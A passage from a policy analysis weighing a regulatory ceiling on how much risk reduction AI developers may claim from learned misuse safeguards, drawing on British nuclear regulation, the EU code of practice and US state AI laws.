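Independent assessment is probably the least controversial option. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. But an audit is less reliable if the developer can pick the assessor. Suppose five test teams each have an independent, even chance of finding a universal bypass. A developer who hires all five and submits only the best result has a 97% chance of a clean report. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make developers register every assessment before it starts and submit all the results.

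Capping each safeguard separately is the weakest design, because a developer could claim credit for each of several near-copies of one classifier. A regulator could require proof that every added safeguard differs meaningfully from the others, but that proof would then matter more than the cap.

One cap on all learned safeguards closes that gap, though developers would argue about what counts as learned, and human review is the hardest case to settle. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of dangerous requests and staff stop 99% of the ones it flags. Together they miss 10.9% of dangerous requests, mostly because the staff never see the 10% that the classifier doesn't flag. If the rule treated the staff as a separate safeguard that misses 1 in 100, the developer could multiply the two miss rates and claim that only 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests gets through. The rule therefore has to count any safeguard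 that acts only on a classifier's output as part of the learned group.

Requiring a non-learned barrier makes more sense for AI agents than for chatbots, and for some harms than for others. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, applies to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. A non-learned barrier against manipulation is hard to imagine, because the persuasive text itself does the harm. For the other risks, the regulator could test the barrier with the learned safeguards switched off to see whether it works without them.

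The nuclear regulator requires less of operators who have such a barrier. Where conventional measures control the risk, the operator need only show that a failure of the AI could not lead to harm (ONR, 2024). An AI regulator could do the same for developers.

The European code already asks developers to say which attackers their security should keep from stealing a model, and it describes those attackers by their effort. Its glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes one kind as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A regulator could describe the people a chatbot's safeguards must withstand in the same way. Ten testers working full time for three months would put in about 4,800 hours. If they found no way past the safeguards, and every hour had the same chance of success, the result would support a claim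 that an attacker with ten hours has at most a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. AISI had broken every system it tested, so few developers could expect to pass. The regulator would also have to revise the figure often, because AI tools keep reducing the work an attack takes.

Credit that expires allows for the possibility that the tested system no longer exists. ONR points out that unplanned changes, such as a shift in the data a system receives, can invalidate earlier assurance claims just as planned upgrades can. The code has something close to an expiry rule. Developers must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their reasons for releasing a model. They must then update their report if one of those conditions arises, if the model changes materially, or after a serious incident or near miss. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before releasing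 it. The most capable models need an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Expiry can also discourage developers from finding and fixing bypasses. If every change cancels the credit, a developer that learns of a bypass has a reason to delay the fix until it can pay for a full assessment, and a developer that never looks for bypasses keeps its credit longest. A regulator could avoid both problems by letting an emergency fix restore the old credit for, say, 30 days, and by ending all credit after six months whether or not anyone has found a bypass.

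The most promising design would set a single cap covering all learned safeguards and give developers credit up to that cap only after independent assessment, for six months at a time. Agents capable of grave harm would also need a non-learned barrier. Researchers have not agreed how to measure attacker effort, so for now it is more useful for specifying how hard assessors should try than as the cap itself.

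### The case for a ceiling

Much of the published support for either side comes from related debates about risk thresholds and nuclear regulation, not from arguments about ceilings on reliability claims for AI safeguards.

The most practical argument for a ceiling is that it is easy to enforce. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that a definite line for unacceptable risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept, and simplifies the decision to take stronger precautions. It was writing about risk tiers for AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to a ceiling. An official can read a safety case and see whether it counts more than a tenfold reduction from learned safeguards. Checking the developer's bypass tests takes access to the model and specialists, and regulators are short of specialists. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code expected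 it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but still wanted the safety unit of the EU's AI Office to grow to 100 staff.

Regulators can easily check whether a developer has obeyed a ceiling, but not the claims it makes to compensate. A developer that loses credit for its classifiers will look for credit elsewhere, perhaps by claiming that identity checks deter nine in ten attackers. Regulators would then have to judge a claim supported by even less evidence. A ceiling saves them work only if they treat such claims with equal suspicion.

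A ceiling also removes much of the incentive to report optimistic test figures. If a safety case can claim a bypass rate no lower than 1 in 10, a developer gains nothing in it by reporting 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, so it has less reason to choose easy attacks or leave out unfavorable results. A developer whose safeguard misses 1 in 5 attacks would still like to report 1 in 10, but its safety case would be wrong by a factor of 2. Without a ceiling, it could claim 1 in 1,000 and be wrong by a factor of 200.

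Finally, a ceiling pushes developers towards diverse protection, as the need for a stronger combined claim did at Sizewell B. Design rules can have the same effect without a number. In *Nuclear regulations in transition*, Bishop (2025) recalls a case in which regulation worked well. A proposed design broke the established principle that a less critical system should not be able to change the behaviour of a more critical one, and it was not accepted. This example supports requiring a separate barrier more than capping a reliability figure.

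Opponents can answer that a chatbot developer may have no other kind of protection available, and would then have to restrict who uses the model, make it less capable or keep it off the market. Supporters can accept that result for the gravest harms, because the alternative is to rely entirely on safeguards whose strength nobody can establish. Their argument is much weaker for lesser harms, where occasional failures are tolerable and the developer can learn from them.

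### The case against

A ceiling of 1 in 10 would be arbitrary, because nobody can derive it from the evidence on AI safeguards, and 1 in 5 or 1 in 20 would be just as defensible. But AI laws already depend on round numbers. Those in California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

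A bigger danger is that the number will stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the chairs' statement, only a handful of models passed that threshold when the Act was adopted, but hundreds might within a few years. California's law guards against this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year. A ceiling would need a similar review that could raise or lower it.

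Developers may also treat the cap as a figure they can claim without evidence. If a regulator announces that learned safeguards can claim at most 1 in 10, a developer may enter 1 in 10 for whatever classifier it has. Regulators should therefore pair the cap with a worse default, as ONR does when it assigns an unjustified computer a probability of failure on demand of 3 in 10. ONR also expects a stronger explanation of a system for more important safety claims. This works because inspectors can reject a weak justification. Where nobody has that power, the objection is very hard to answer, and it is the best reason not to copy the nuclear rule directly into current AI law.

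A cap could also discourage better safeguards. Suppose a developer spends $10 million to cut its bypass rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. With claims capped at 1 in 10, its safety case doesn't improve. Developers would still have some reason to invest, because they would have fewer successful attacks to deal with. That reason is weakest for rare catastrophes, since a developer might never see the attack it prevented.

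A regulator could reduce this problem by letting the cap change as evidence improves. For AI-based systems in nuclear plants, ONR suggests that operators may need extra protection during commissioning and early operation, until they understand the risks better. An AI regulator could begin with a strict cap and say what evidence would justify relaxing it, which would give developers a reason to collect that evidence. The EU code also recognises that developers may find more efficient ways to achieve equal or better safety, and says these deserve consideration for wider use.

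The remaining objection is that a ceiling may block systems that are safer than what they replace. ONR warns that people with fixed ideas about what a regulator will accept can become too conservative and keep out more effective solutions. Suppose human inspectors miss 1 defect in 50 and a neural network misses 1 in 500. If the network can't be credited with a miss rate below 1 in 10, it looks five times worse than the inspectors, although it is ten times better.

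The ceiling should therefore not apply when an operator compares a new system directly with the one it replaces. The operator needs only about 230 representative tests without a failure to show, at 99% confidence, that the network misses no more than 1 in 50. This exemption does not help with misuse safeguards, which usually replace nothing. With these, a ceiling may mean that people have to wait for a useful model or go without it. Limiting the ceiling to the gravest harms would reduce this problem, but it would still hinder some useful biology and cybersecurity work.

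British nuclear regulation faces a similar complaint. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made 47 recommendations in its final report of November 2025, and the government accepted all of them in March 2026, according to ONR. One is for a national programme to increase the nuclear industry's use of digital technologies, including AI. The taskforce's interim report, as Bishop describes it in a comment, criticises companies for taking the duty to reduce risk to an extreme and being reluctant to challenge the regulator, which can make designs more complex and expensive. Bishop thinks the report makes some valid points, and suggests that operators and regulators agree on ground rules for proportionality away from the pressure of a live project. Neither Bishop's comment nor ONR's summary of the review mentions claim limits.

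### What AI regulators can require

ONR's limits have force because of its other powers. It licenses sites, inspects them, examines the evidence in safety cases and can withhold permission for an activity. It can also take enforcement action if an operator breaks the rules. The main AI laws and the EU code give regulators much less power.

| Regime | Does it require a reliability figure for safeguards? | Does it require a safety margin? | Who checks the developer's or operator's work? | Does the regulator approve the system first? |
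| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British nuclear regulation | Usually, for safety systems | Yes | Independent assessors and ONR | Yes, where ONR's permission is needed |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Third parties, as the developer decides | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Third parties, as the developer decides | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | No |
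| EU code of practice | No, estimates may be verbal | Yes, but the developer chooses its size | External evaluators, with exceptions | No |

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. The developer chooses the thresholds and decides which safeguards are adequate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes very similar duties from January 2027. It also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The items the act lists for the statement are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, none of which concerns safety, so the requirement is only a little like a licence.

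Illinois goes further by requiring an audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among the three states. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, sets sensible conditions. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on the developer's internal controls. But as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements. A developer could therefore pass by following an undemanding framework.

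All three state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They set no acceptable frequency for such incidents, so they provide no safety target to combine with a ceiling. Their definitions exclude the risk from information that is already public, but only if it is available from a source other than a general AI model. A developer therefore cannot use that exclusion merely because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answer.

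The EU code is the only one of the four AI regimes to require a safety margin. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for people circumventing, deactivating or subverting safeguards, and they must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their decision depends on it. But the developer defines what is acceptable, may express the risk with a word such as "moderate", and decides whether to go ahead. The AI Office normally receives the developer's report by the day of release, though it may allow up to 15 more business days for the full report if the developer sends an interim version without delay. The code is voluntary, and following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

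Stronger powers may be hard to obtain, at least in the United States. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor objected that the original bill was not specific enough, and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. A fixed ceiling would at least be specific, but unless someone examined the evidence, it would be little more than a reporting rule.

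### Where a ceiling could attach

The EU code offers the best fit, because a ceiling is one way to define a minimum safety margin. The code tells developers to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance, which could define a margin as too small if the developer's decision depends on learned safeguards reducing risk more than tenfold. Developers' reports should already contain the necessary information, since they have to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full capabilities, much as ONR compares a plant with an unprotected one. If the estimates are verbal, however, nobody can tell whether moving from "high" to "moderate" is a tenfold reduction, so the AI Office would have to ask for at least rough numbers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide, so a ceiling there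 could have influence outside Europe.

In the United States, a technical standard looks like the easiest route. All three state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If a standards body adopted a ceiling, developers would have to address it, and any that declined to follow it would probably have to explain why in public. Once a developer had put the ceiling into its framework, an Illinois auditor could check whether the developer kept to it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the industry has about a year and a half from the Illinois law's passage to build auditing expertise. Auditors will be settling their methods during that time, so it would be a good time to propose a rule about safeguard credit.

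New York's new AI office could use its rulemaking power to address these claims. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls that power broad, but the statutory text focuses on implementing the act and on further reporting and publication. A rule requiring developers to disclose how much credit they give each safeguard would therefore be legally safer than one capping how much they can claim. Disclosure would still be useful because most developers don't publish this figure now.

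A ceiling could also take effect through the laws against misleading statements. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a respected body had published a ceiling, a developer who claimed a thousandfold reduction from classifiers alone would find it harder to defend the claim as reasonable. The maximum penalty for a first violation is only $1 million in each state, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer.

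A government can be stricter as a customer. It can write a ceiling into a contract, ask to see the evidence and refuse to buy, which gives it some of ONR's powers without a new law. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. But such a contract mainly protects the government's own use of the model, and an attacker is more likely to use the public version, which the contract may not cover.

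Insurers could apply a ceiling to the risk reduction they credit to safeguards when they set prices. Suppose a developer without safeguards would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured damage, an expected loss of $1 million a year. An insurer that credits the safeguards with a thousandfold reduction would price that loss at $1,000, while one that allows only a tenfold reduction would price it at $100,000. Unlike an auditor, the insurer loses its own money if it believes an inflated claim, but only up to the policy limit. If the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer has little financial reason to care whether an attack causes $1 billion or $100 billion in damage.
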